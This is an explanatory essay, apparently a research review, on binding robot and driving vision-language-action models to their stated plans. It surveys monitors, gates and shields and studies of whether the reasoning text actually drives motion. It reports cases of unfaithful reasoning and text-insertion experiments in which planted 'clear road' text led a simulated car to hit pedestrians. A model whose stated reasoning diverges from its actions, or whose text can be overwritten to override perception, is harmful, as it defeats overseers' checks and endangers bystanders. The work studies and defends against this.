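# Should a robot's stated plan be binding on its own controller?

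## Robots that state a plan, and what it means to bind them to it

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot motions. Engineers use VLAs to control robot arms, humanoids and cars. Before it outputs a motion, a reasoning VLA generates text that briefly describes the scene and what the robot will do next. The description of the next action is the robot's stated plan. A kitchen robot arm might output "put the knife in the drawer" and then a sequence of joint movements.

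The basic design does not guarantee that the knife ends up in the drawer. To get closer to a guarantee, a designer can make the plan binding by adding a separate mechanism that compares each proposed motion with the plan and stops any that do not fit. How much this mechanism can achieve depends on how these models produce their text and motion.

### From images to text to motion

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the design its usual name in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The embodied version adds steps about the robot's own body and surroundings. The researchers started from OpenVLA, an open model that maps an image and an instruction straight to a motion, and trained it to generate a fixed series of texts first. The model rephrases the task, lists a high-level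 plan, picks the current subtask, and names a simple movement such as "move left". It then gives the pixel position of the gripper and the names and outlines of the objects in view, and finally outputs the motion.

On tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the added text raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, and people could correct the robot by editing its text in ordinary language. The added text also slowed the robot down, because the reasoning version generates 350 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) for each movement, compared with 7 for OpenVLA. To reduce the delay, Zawalski and colleagues also tried keeping the high-level plan fixed for several movements at a time.

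Human operators steered the robot through the recorded demonstrations long before object detectors and a large language model annotated the recordings with plans and reasons. The robot's model therefore learned from plans and reasons that no operator had acted on.

Driving models follow the same pattern. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) treats camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning text and the trajectory as one sequence, and the model predicts each part from all the earlier ones. The trajectory is a list of 64 future positions and headings, ten per second. To keep the text concrete, annotators labelled each training example with at most one decision about speed and one about steering, chosen from a fixed list of fifteen driving decisions such as yielding, lane keeping or a lane change. A typical output of the later Alpamayo 1.5 reads "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead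 since it is red." *Alpamayo-R1* lists runtime safety cross-checks among the things such text might make possible.

Other systems generate plans at several levels of detail. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), an orchestrator model plans the whole task and sends instructions in words to a second model that moves the robot. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator checks the weather forecast and sends an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The second model breaks this into picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and can break that down again into moving the gripper to the left. Anyone binding this robot to its plan has to decide which of these plans is binding. *Thinking VLA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an image to the plan. The model names a subgoal, generates an image of how the scene should look afterwards, writes a second text on how to get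 there, and then outputs the motion.

A robot may also act without stating a plan. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small in-car model that saves computing time in routine driving by generating reasoning only when the situation requires it. A mechanism that enforces plans needs a rule for the steps when the model generates no reasoning. The rule can hold the car to its last plan, which may be out of date, or allow any motion.

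### Why the motion can depart from the text

The reason is visible in the formula for a reasoning VLA. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write it, in effect, as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

where o is the observation (mostly camera images), z is the text and a is the motion. The first factor is the model generating text from what the cameras show. The second is the controller, meaning whatever part of the system turns a plan and sensor readings into motion. The text z is one input to the controller, and the observation o is another. If the two suggest different motions, nothing in the formula gives the text priority.

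*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alpamayo produces its reasoning and its motion. A vision-language model reads the images, the prompt and the car's recent motion, and generates the reasoning. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into values for acceleration and curvature. At every layer, the action expert can access all of the first network's stored representations of the images, recent motion and prompt, as well as of the reasoning text. Kim and colleagues estimated, on 100 driving clips, how much the model's errors would change if they removed individual units of the vision-language model. In the late layers, the units that mattered for generating text mostly processed text, while those that mattered for the motion also processed images and recent motion. This shows that information from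 the cameras can reach the steering without passing through the reasoning text, though it doesn't show which has more influence when the two conflict.

A model can generate the right text but the wrong motion. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that names the can of soup in its text but closes its gripper on the cream cheese.

The direct route also serves a purpose, though. As long as plans are short, the controller needs the images to carry them out. "Put the knife in the drawer" does not include the drawer's position, and no one-sentence plan contains 64 waypoints.

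### Degrees of binding

Designers can give a robot's stated plan more or less power over its motion. In the weakest arrangement, the system logs or displays the plan, and the motion goes ahead regardless of the plan's content. Gemini Robotics 1.5 is an example. It presents the visible text as a way for people to inspect what the robot is about to do and predict its next steps, which works only as well as the text predicts the motion.

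A monitor, a program that checks proposed motions while the robot runs, can raise an alarm when a motion does not match the stated plan. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) presents one for Alpamayo 1.5. The monitor gives the text of the plan and the trajectory to a judge, a language model that scores whether the two agree. It describes the trajectory relative to the lane on the map so that the judge does not mistake an ordinary bend for a lane change. The alarm does not change the motion, so someone or something has to act on it, and the trajectory covers only the next 6.4 seconds.

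The plan starts to affect what the robot does once the system uses it to choose among candidate motions. Wu and colleagues have the model propose several motions for the same plan, simulate the outcome of each, and ask a vision-language model which outcome fits the plan best. The robot then carries out that motion. This method fails when none of the candidates fits the plan. If the plan calls for a different object but every candidate ends with the cream cheese in the gripper, a system that simply takes the top score will still fetch the cream cheese.

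A stated plan becomes binding in the strict sense when a gate between the controller and the motors blocks any motion that does not fit the plan. The designer must then decide what the robot does after the gate blocks a motion. The robot can stand still, request another motion from the model, or hand over to a simpler and more trusted controller, an arrangement engineers call the Simplex architecture.

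The strongest form drops the comparison and gives the controller only the plan. Foutter and colleagues formalize this as a chain in which each stage depends only on the stage before it, so the last factor in the formula shrinks from π(a | z, o) to p(a | z_K), where z_K is the final piece of text. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in such a system, the car has to turn right, because the controller doesn't receive the images that could restore the original motion. They use the chain to define text that truly reflects how the model arrives at its motion. A controller built this way would need the text to contain everything required to drive, but their final piece of text is a pair of labels, one for speed and one for steering, that don't describe the curve of the road.

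Existing systems only partly match this form. The robot-navigation model that NVIDIA (2026) released in December outputs waypoints, each with two coordinates and a heading, and a separate motion controller carries them out. The controller depends on these waypoints, but the model computes them from the images, so any sentence it generates alongside them does not control the robot. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model gives the other an instruction in words, but the receiving model also has its own view of the scene, so its actions need not depend on the instruction alone. To make a readable plan sufficient for control, a designer would have to add positions and speeds, and most people could then no longer read it at a glance.

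### What a gate checks, and how harm gets past it

For a plan p, let C(p) be the set of motions that count as carrying out p in the current scene. An ideal gate passes a proposed motion m if m is in C(p) and stops it otherwise.

A robot arm is in a kitchen where someone is making tea. It is told to clear the worktop, and its stated plan is "put the knife in the drawer". Reducing this sentence to a standard form makes it easier to say what belongs in C(p). *OGAM* (2026), a design for monitoring VLAs, does this with users' commands, using a language model to strip out the irrelevant words and turn a request about wine and a wine rack into move(wine, wine-rack). The kitchen plan becomes move(knife, drawer), and C(p) contains every motion that starts with the knife on the worktop and ends with the knife in the drawer. This very large set includes slow motions, fast ones, and ones that carry the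 knife point first.

Now suppose that the arm injures someone while the gate is running. The gate had either stopped the proposed motion or passed it. If it had stopped it, the injury came from whatever the arm did instead. If it had passed it, then the arm either moved as the gate had predicted or it did not, and if it did not, the fault lies in the execution. That leaves a motion that passed and went as predicted. Either it lay in C(p), and the plan permitted the harm, or it lay outside, and the check made an error. Every case falls under exactly one of these headings, so the probabilities add up:

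P(harm) = P(plan permits it) + P(check errs) + P(execution departs) + P(response does it)

where each term on the right is the probability that harm occurs in that way.

A plan can permit a harmful motion. The arm may swing the knife point first, at full speed, past the forearm of a person reaching for a cup. Because the knife still lands in the drawer, the motion is in C(p), and a perfect gate would pass it. Yu and colleagues found the same problem in driving. Among 100 trajectories whose accompanying text human annotators had approved, nine were unsafe, and two of those nine did what the text described. In those two, the manoeuvre was acceptable but the way it was performed was not. Worse, a plan may be harmful as stated, for example because a child has a hand in the drawer. Comparing the motion with the plan cannot help in either case, but a shield could. A shield enforces a fixed rule,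 such as a speed limit near people, whatever the plan is.

The check can also be wrong. For example, the controller proposes to let go of the knife just above the front edge of the drawer. From a ceiling camera, this looks much like letting go of it inside the drawer, so the judge accepts the motion and the knife drops onto someone's foot. With a better camera angle or a better judge, the check would have rejected the motion.

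In the third case, the plan is sensible and the check is correct, but the handle is wet and the knife slips out of the gripper halfway through. The gate approved the plan based on a predicted outcome, which differed from the actual one. Wu and colleagues could predict outcomes in their simulated experiments by running copies of the simulated environment. A real kitchen can't be copied this way, so a gate on a real arm has to rely on an approximate model of it. People also move, so a path that was clear during the check may be blocked two seconds later.

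Finally, the response to an alarm can itself cause harm. If the controller issues a command to carry the knife to the dining table and the gate correctly blocks it, the arm may freeze with the blade at the height of a seated child's face. If the gate instead cuts the power, the gripper may open and drop the knife. A robot without a gate cannot cause harm in this way, and false alarms make such harm more frequent because they trigger the same response.

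Improving the check shrinks the second term of the sum and, by cutting false alarms, part of the fourth. It does not reduce the harm from harmful plans or slipping knives. Compared with having no gate, a gate prevents the harm from the off-plan motions it catches but adds the harm from its refusals. Even a gate with an excellent detection rate can do more harm than good if the way it stops the robot is dangerous.

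### The case for and the case against

One argument for binding a robot to its stated plan is that the plan is a specification nobody had to write by hand. Engineers can only check a motion against some statement of what the robot should be doing, and for open-ended tasks no one can write that statement in advance for every kitchen and every junction. A reasoning VLA produces one for the situation at hand, in terms of knives, drawers and lanes, and engineers can check the motion against it without access to the inside of the network. Yu and colleagues propose using the text this way, and their data give some reason to think that a mismatch is a warning sign. Of the 26 trajectories that did not match an approved text, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did match. The evidence is limited to nine unsafe cases from one model in simulated scenes, but the tenfold difference in rates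 is hard to dismiss. Human annotators had also removed the bad texts beforehand, which no one will do for a robot at work.

The main argument against binding a robot to its stated plan is that the text may be worse than the motion. In that screening, Yu and colleagues judged 50 of 150 texts unreliable, mostly because the text relied on something that the images did not support. (They had picked scenes for variety, so the share in ordinary driving could be quite different.) One text proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was coming the other way. A controller with its own view of that car might well propose to stay in lane, and a gate that enforced the text would block the safe motion. The direct route from images to motion, which lets a robot break a good plan, also lets it avoid a bad one. Training can make the imbalance worse. When Foutter and colleagues had a person compare 200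 driving samples from before and after a round of reinforcement learning, the trajectories had often improved while the text had stayed the same or deteriorated. They also point out that a model's text can match its motion perfectly even if the model computes the motion without using the text. A gate on such a model would bind the controller to text that had no part in producing the motion.

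## Testing whether the controller already follows the plan

Before building a gate, a designer needs to measure the coupling between the stated plan and the motion, meaning how much the model's motion changes when the content of its plan is changed. If the coupling is zero, the model computes the text and the trajectory separately from the same camera images, and a gate only compares them. The two may agree on thousands of ordinary journeys because training made them match in common situations, but that agreement gives no reason to expect the car to follow its plan at an unusual junction. If the gate raised an alarm, rewriting the plan would not change the motion.

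When the controller is strongly coupled to the plan, rewriting the plan changes the motion, but a mistaken plan also makes the motion wrong. A gate that checks only whether the motion is consistent with the plan will still pass that motion.

### What it means to follow the plan

Foutter and colleagues call a model's reasoning functional if generating it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrives at its motion. Reasoning could be functional without being faithful. For example, training on written reasons might teach a network to attend to traffic lights, and the network could then brake for a red light whatever text it generated. The higher success rate of Zawalski and colleagues' robot shows that its reasoning is functional, while people's ability to redirect the robot by editing its text bears on whether that reasoning is faithful.

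Faithfulness itself comes in a strong and a weak form. The strong form, mechanistic faithfulness, concerns what happens when someone intervenes on the text. For the final piece of text z_K, the definition amounts to

p(a | do(z_K = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where "do" means that someone overwrites the text with z′ instead of waiting for the model to generate it. This is the condition that their chain of stages imposes, in which the controller receives only the plan. Short plans rule out an exact match in practice, but a designer can measure how close a model comes. The weak form, behavioural faithfulness, requires no intervention. An evaluator takes recorded outputs and checks whether the text and the motion fit together.

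Foutter and colleagues argue that such consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient. They split the text into a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a driving decision z₃, and define

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

where R is 1 if a perfect judge finds the pair consistent and 0 if not. Suppose the model is mechanistically faithful. Each piece then depends only on the piece before it, so everything in the trajectory traces back through the decision and the justification to the scene. Every pair passes, and F is 1 for every output. It follows that one genuine mismatch anywhere is enough to show that the model is not mechanistically faithful. The converse fails, since text can also match a motion that it did not help to produce.

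The proof assumes that a stage that depends only on the previous stage also interprets that stage correctly. A controller that received only the plan, but turned left whenever the plan was "turn right", would satisfy the equation above and fail the check. A mismatch can therefore mean that the controller ignored the plan or misread it, and these two problems have different remedies.

The researchers also looked for coupling between text and trajectory without intervening, by comparing 200 Alpamayo samples from before and after reinforcement learning. A person judged whether the older and newer texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the image, and the researchers counted how often the newer version's trajectory came closer to the human driver's. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the newer version also had the better text, but it also improved in scenes where neither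 text fitted the image and in some where the person preferred the older text. When the two texts were similar, accuracy along the direction of travel improved about equally whether or not the text fitted the scene.

When a controller's trajectories improve while the text of its plan stays the same, its motion may be improving independently of the text, or the controller may have learned to carry out the same plan more precisely.

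In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Foutter and colleagues used an image model to insert hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded properly to the hazard in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its trajectory in 15.4%, but it did so in both, for matching reasons, in only 4.6%. If the text and trajectory were independent, both would be proper responses in about 2.6% of cases by chance, and in a sample this small the difference is only one or two scenes. In one scene, the text stated that the car would yield to the cyclist, but the trajectory went around the cyclist without slowing down.

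### Replacing the plan and measuring the motion

Editing the text gives more direct evidence. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) have a model generate its text and trajectory for a scene. They then replace the text and have the model recompute the trajectory from the same images, recent motion and random seed. For example, a plan to nudge left around a truck stopped on the right might be replaced with a plan to nudge right around a truck stopped on the left. The raw effect is the average distance between corresponding points of the two trajectories.

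Some of that distance may come from the wording, because a network can react to an unfamiliar phrase whatever it means. The researchers therefore also feed in a paraphrase with the same meaning, and subtract its effect:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the distance between two trajectories. Finally, they need a scale, since half a metre may be a lot for one model and little for another. They blank the cameras, measure how far the trajectory moves, and express Δ as a share of that distance. A score of 20% means that the edit moves the trajectory one fifth as far as blinding the model does.

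Manalu and colleagues applied this test to four driving models. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then its waypoints as one sequence. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and passes a compressed summary to a separate planner. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 both use the architecture with the action expert, but Alpamayo 1.5 received additional reinforcement learning. They report average distances in metres, which the table expresses as percentages of the camera effect. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes.

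| Model and scenes | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Meaningless filler | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 1% | 1% | 17% | 19% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 1% | 4% | 17% | 26% |
| ORION, DriveLM | −1% | 4% | 1% | 8% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 18% | 14% | 3% | 0% |

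Deleting the reasoning text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. They seem to depend more on having something in the place where the reasoning goes than on its content. Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. All three changes of meaning shift its trajectory, by 14 to 19% of the camera effect, while deleting the text has no more effect than paraphrasing it. A designer who tested this model only by deleting its text would wrongly conclude that the text has no influence. Perhaps the text usually agrees with the images, so deleting it removes no information, and its influence shows only when the two conflict.

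Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, even for Alpamayo 1.5. That judgement depends heavily on their scale, which counts the effect of blanking the cameras as 100%. Blanking them moves the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by more than nine metres, because the model no longer has any information about where the road goes. A car that perfectly followed "nudge right" instead of "nudge left" would end up only a metre or two from its original path, so it would score far below 100% too. Without a figure for a fully obedient controller, we cannot tell whether 19% means that the car mostly ignores the plan or mostly follows it. In absolute terms, rewriting the decision moved the end of the trajectory 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. If that shift is sideways, it is more than half the width of an ordinary lane.

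The distance also doesn't measure direction, so a car that speeds up when its new plan is to stop scores as well as one that brakes. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to bind a robot to its plan, because a plan that changes the car's motion in the wrong direction is worse than one that has no effect.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared text and motion without editing anything. In scenes where a model stated a leftward or rightward manoeuvre, they checked which side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, with matches in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1. The median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories were one centimetre apart.

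Negating AutoVLA's decision moves its trajectory by only about 1% of the camera effect, so the decision has little influence on the motion, even though these counts make AutoVLA look like the model that follows its plan. The text and the motion agree because something else determines both, most likely the images or the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives with each scene. Foutter and colleagues allow for this case in their argument.

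The Alpamayo models may have scored poorly largely because of how the researchers measured direction. They judged left or right by the trajectory's endpoint, which a bend in the road can move much further than a nudge can. Yu and colleagues give an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 plans to nudge left around a trash bin on a road that bends right. After 6.4 seconds, the trajectory ends 6.58 metres to the right of the line along which the car was initially pointing. The endpoint measure would count this as a contradiction, even though the car moved left within its lane as planned, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

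If most of Alpamayo's left and right decisions are nudges of this kind, and roads bend left about as often as right, the endpoint would fall on the stated side about half the time even if the car carried out every nudge. The median endpoints would also lie close together. A model whose path was unrelated to its stated direction would produce the same numbers, so they can't show whether the car follows its plan. We can only infer that curvature explains much of the result, because Manalu and colleagues do not report the counts relative to the lane. Yu and colleagues' annotators could see the road, and they found 74 of 100 outputs from the same model consistent. But their sample also included plans for braking and following, and excluded unreliable texts, so it doesn't show how often Alpamayo nudges the wrong way. Curvature cannot explain the whole result, since Manalu and colleagues also show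 individual scenes in which the stated nudge does not happen.

AutoVLA's high score on the same PhysicalAI-AV scenes does not necessarily rule out the effect of bends. On DriveLM, its "left" and "right" trajectories end about seven metres apart, which suggests turns at junctions more than nudges within a lane. The endpoint is a good measure for turns.

A cleaner test would keep the scene fixed, give the model a leftward plan and then a rightward one, and subtract one trajectory from the other. The bend is the same in both, so it would cancel out. The editing experiment already produces such trajectories, but its published results give distances without directions.

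### Why other tests reach different verdicts

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did record the direction, at least for speeding up and slowing down. They ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and replaced each model's text while it drove on empty roads. For the Alpamayo models, they rebuilt the stored representations that the action expert reads to match exactly what it would have read if the model had generated the new text itself. As a control, they reinserted each model's own text in the same way, and the Alpamayo trajectories did not change at all.

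Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover 0.35 metres less over the next two seconds when given a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in the lane, and 0.39 metres less when given one about a stationary car. When given a sentence about accelerating on a clear road, it planned to go 0.08 metres further. These differences add up as the car drives. After 5.9 seconds with the stationary-car sentence inserted at every step, the car had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have. On a second route, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck in front of speed bumps and animals that existed only in its text, and failed to finish in all four attempts. It finished every time when the text about accelerating was inserted instead. In Alpamayo-R1, the two stopping sentences shortened the planned distance by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres.

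Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text affects how the car moves, but not through its meaning. Text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made ORION drive faster, at 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. A text that ORION generated while the car was braking shortened the planned path by about 0.4 metres when inserted elsewhere, and it had the same effect with its words in random order. Replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, roughly doubled the effect. The controller responds to patterns in the words that have nothing to do with driving. Yet on a lenient measure of whether text and motion agree about speed, ORION scored between 74% and 100% in every scenario, while Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to timing, because Alpamayo 1.5 brakes early and is already crawling when its text still calls for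 slowing down.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) comes to the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 and calls its reasoning "functionally decorative". The researchers took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and inserted five texts, each calling for a different response: caution, an emergency stop, acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5's five trajectories stayed close together, even when the researchers also masked the camera images and the car's recent motion. The five texts made no difference to OpenREAD, another driving model, as long as it had the images, but its trajectories spread apart once the researchers masked the images.

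This is the weakest evidence of the three. It comes from a single scene, and the researchers judged the spread of trajectories by eye from plots, where an effect of 0.35 metres would be hard to see. The images also showed a green light and an open junction, which strongly favoured driving on. The result without images is harder to explain, because the text should then have been the main source of information left. A technical fault may have kept the inserted text from reaching the action expert, and anyone repeating the test should rule that out before concluding that the model ignores its plan.

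*CausalDriveBench* also includes a different test, which puts a hypothetical change into the prompt, such as a light turning red, and compares the model's trajectory with a reference for the changed scene. In 34% of 1,000 such cases, Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory stayed essentially the same, and in 17% it changed in the right way. But the images still showed the real scene, and a car is arguably right to keep driving by what its cameras show. Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation, across 13 models, between answering causal questions well and predicting trajectories well. That result compares skills between models, so it doesn't show whether any one model's plan steers its motion.

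Much of the disagreement between Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues is over what counts as a "weak" or "strong" effect. Manalu and colleagues compare the effect of the text with the effect of blinding the model, which is very large. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with the spread of the measurements, and an effect of 0.35 metres is about one standard deviation, which statisticians call large. Both groups find that the text's meaning has little effect on ORION, and that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to changes of meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1 does.

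The results also depend on the scenes and the edits. A car can brake for an imaginary pedestrian on any empty road, but it can nudge right only if there is room. CARLA's artificial images also differ from the real footage NVIDIA used to train the Alpamayo models. Nguyen and colleagues expect this difference to weaken the images' influence, and they treat their effect sizes as upper bounds.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations that NVIDIA reconstructed from real drives. They used a separate model to steer the text, as it was generated, towards statements that model rated as correct, without changing Alpamayo itself. On the 300 clips where the car normally strayed furthest from the human driver's path, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Off-road driving did not change significantly, and neither did collisions over all 888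 clips. Still, the researchers altered only the text, so the effect that Nguyen and colleagues found is not just a product of unfamiliar images.

The same method did not improve the success rate of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. Its text became more accurate, but the success rate stayed at about 78%. In another test on 100 simulated tasks, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Editing the text did affect the gripper, whose commands differed from the original run in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited steps, but the changes had no clear relation to the meaning of the edit. When the text described an upcoming grasp or release, the fingers moved accordingly in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15%, and barely moved in the rest.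 In some of those remaining cases, the arm may not yet have reached the object it was about to grasp.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), however, tested the same DeepThinkVLA on tasks where only language reveals the goal. The researchers corrupted the instruction, then supplied the reasoning that the model generates from the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Karnik and colleagues had left the instruction intact, so the arm could find out what to do without its reasoning.

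Most of these results fit the idea that text influences motion to the extent that the other inputs leave the choice open. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by placing real obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 while inserting text describing a clear road. Without the inserted text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When the obstacle was a car filling the lane, the text had no effect and the car stopped. The coupling between text and motion therefore depends partly on the scene, and an average across scenes can hide the cases that matter most.

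### What the result means for a designer

If the motion changes in the direction of the new plan, as Alpamayo 1.5's braking does, the plan already works as a control input. A gate should rarely have to intervene, and when it does, generating a better plan makes sense. The danger is then that the plan itself is wrong. The car that hit the pedestrian was following its text about a clear road, so a perfect consistency check would have let it continue. For such a model, the designer should put more effort into checking the plan against the scene and keep a shield that does not depend on the plan.

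If the motion changes but not in the stated direction, as with ORION, rewriting the plan is dangerous. An operator who corrected ORION's text to include a pedestrian would make the car go faster. The gate can still block motions that do not fit the plan, but the response to a block must not rely on new text. The designer may also want to keep the form and length of the text constant, since ORION's planned path shortened sharply as the text gained more meaningless words.

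If the motion does not change at all, only the gate enforces the plan. It will raise an alarm whenever the text and the motion, two separate outputs of the model, disagree. The designer should measure how often this happens before deciding whether the robot could still complete its tasks. A disagreement does not show which output is wrong, but it can still be a useful warning. In one respect it is a better warning than in a coupled model, because an error in the text does not automatically carry over to the motion.

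A model with few mismatches still needs an editing test. AutoVLA would do very well under a gate that checked only left and right, but that result would be little evidence of how it behaves when the images and the plan conflict. A designer should run the test on the kinds of scenes where the gate will be used, including some with obstacles that are hard to see. The test should start by putting the model's own text back, which should change nothing, and then substitute a paraphrase, the opposite decision, and the same words in random order. It should measure the signed change in speed or lane position, so that following the edited plan and merely being disturbed by it don't get the same score.

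The test also has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 have the same architecture, but in Manalu and colleagues' experiment, negating the plan moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory about six times as far as Alpamayo-R1's.

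## Choosing which statements in a plan can be enforced

A gate should enforce a plan only if the plan is reliable, meaning true to the scene, safe to follow and coherent. It can enforce a plan only if the plan is precise enough for a program to work out which motions fit it. A plan can have either property without the other. For example, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" may be the right plan, but it has no number that a program can compare with a trajectory. A program can easily check a trajectory against "Move one metre to the left", but that plan is wrong if a car is coming the other way.

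### How often the plan is reliable

Yu and colleagues measured reliability on DriveAlignBench, their collection of 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator, on scenes NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. They first chose scenes to cover 40 categories, such as road type and weather, then added scenes with driving decisions and reasons missing from the collection. When new scenes stopped adding any, they sampled at random.

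The annotators judged each text from the camera images up to the moment of planning, without looking at the trajectory, so a good motion could not excuse a bad plan. A text c counted as reliable in a scene o if it met three criteria:

reliable(c, o) = G(c, o) ∧ S(m(c), o) ∧ L(c, o)

where ∧ means "and", and m(c) is the set of manoeuvres that the text proposes. G is grounding: the images must support every fact that the text uses to justify the manoeuvre, so "stop because the light is red" needs a visibly red light. S is safety: the manoeuvre must not make a collision unavoidable, endanger others, take the car off the road or break a safety-related traffic law. L is coherence: the facts must be a plausible reason for the manoeuvre. A text that proposes moving into a merging vehicle's lane in order to yield to it fails on coherence.

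Of the 50 texts that failed, 43 failed on grounding, 7 on safety and 6 on coherence, and 6 of these texts failed on two criteria. Reliability varied widely between manoeuvres.

| Decision in the text | Reliable texts |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 (38%) |
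| Yield | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Alpamayo does well when the reason for a manoeuvre is plainly visible, and badly when it has to infer which lane leads where or whether a gap is free. The rates based on small counts are imprecise. For yielding, 3 of 8 texts were reliable, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 75%. The difference between keeping and changing lanes, however, is much too large to be chance.

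One person labelled most of the pairs. A second person independently labelled ten of them and agreed on nine. But in a separate set of hazardous scenes, the second person agreed that the plan was reliable in only 13 of 19 cases. If two people with the same images disagree that often in dangerous scenes, a program that screens plans will be hard to build and test.

DriveAlignBench also contains no plans to pull over or to abort a lane change, because Alpamayo rarely or never produces them. A car that has started to change lanes should turn back if the gap in traffic closes, but if the model never produces a plan to turn back, a strict gate will block that motion.

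### What happens when a gate enforces a bad plan

The failure rate of one in three overstates the direct danger. A gate can enforce a manoeuvre without checking the reason given for it, and the manoeuvres in 143 of the 150 texts were safe to carry out. One of the ungrounded texts had the car keep its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was actually in the next lane. Enforcing that would probably delay the car a little.

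The seven unsafe proposals are more serious. Among the 100 pairs with reliable texts, a perfect gate would have stopped the seven unsafe trajectories that departed from the plan. Among the other 50, it could have blocked up to seven trajectories that were safer because they departed from an unsafe plan, though it might also have stopped some of that group's eight unsafe trajectories. These counts are too small to show that enforcement would have helped overall, and its effect depends heavily on what the car does after a block. If the plan is an unsafe overtake, braking prevents the car from carrying it out, but requesting new motions until one fits the plan may lead the car to pull out into oncoming traffic.

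A designer can reduce this risk by treating the less reliable statements as permissions. "Change lanes to the left" would then allow a lane change without requiring one. In the earlier notation, C(change left) would include both staying in the lane and turning back halfway. A mistaken plan could no longer force the car into an occupied gap, and the gate would still stop a lane change that was not in the plan. However, the gate would not detect when the car fails to leave a lane that is about to end.

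Permissions don't help when the plan is to keep the lane and the text has missed something in it. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, looked for omissions in the text of Alpamayo-R1. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded clips and compared the objects in the text with labelled objects near the car. Their score for each text is

F = (objects both named and present) / (objects named, or nearby and relevant)

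and it averaged 35%. A second score, for whether the trajectory performed the stated action, averaged 50%. The mean of the two is 42.5%, which Mayumu and colleagues interpret as text that matches the scene less than half the time.

This interpretation is too harsh, because the training texts for *Alpamayo-R1* include only the factors that motivate the driving decision. On a street with a car ahead, a pedestrian on the pavement, a car in the next lane and cross traffic, a text that correctly named only the car ahead would score 25%. The count of missed pedestrians, 94 in 282 outputs, has the same weakness because it includes people up to 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, many of whom may have been irrelevant to what the car should do. Only 25 outputs named something that was not there. Still, a plan that leaves out a pedestrian sets no condition on how the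 car passes them, so enforcing the plan does not protect them.

When only the random seed changed, the model produced different texts for 88 of the 100 clips, which is the most troubling result for a designer. Some of these texts may differ only in wording, but where the manoeuvre differs, the gate would bind the car to whichever plan the seed happened to produce. A designer could have the model generate several texts and enforce only the manoeuvre they share, but this would take extra computing time at every step.

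### Fog, noise and darkness

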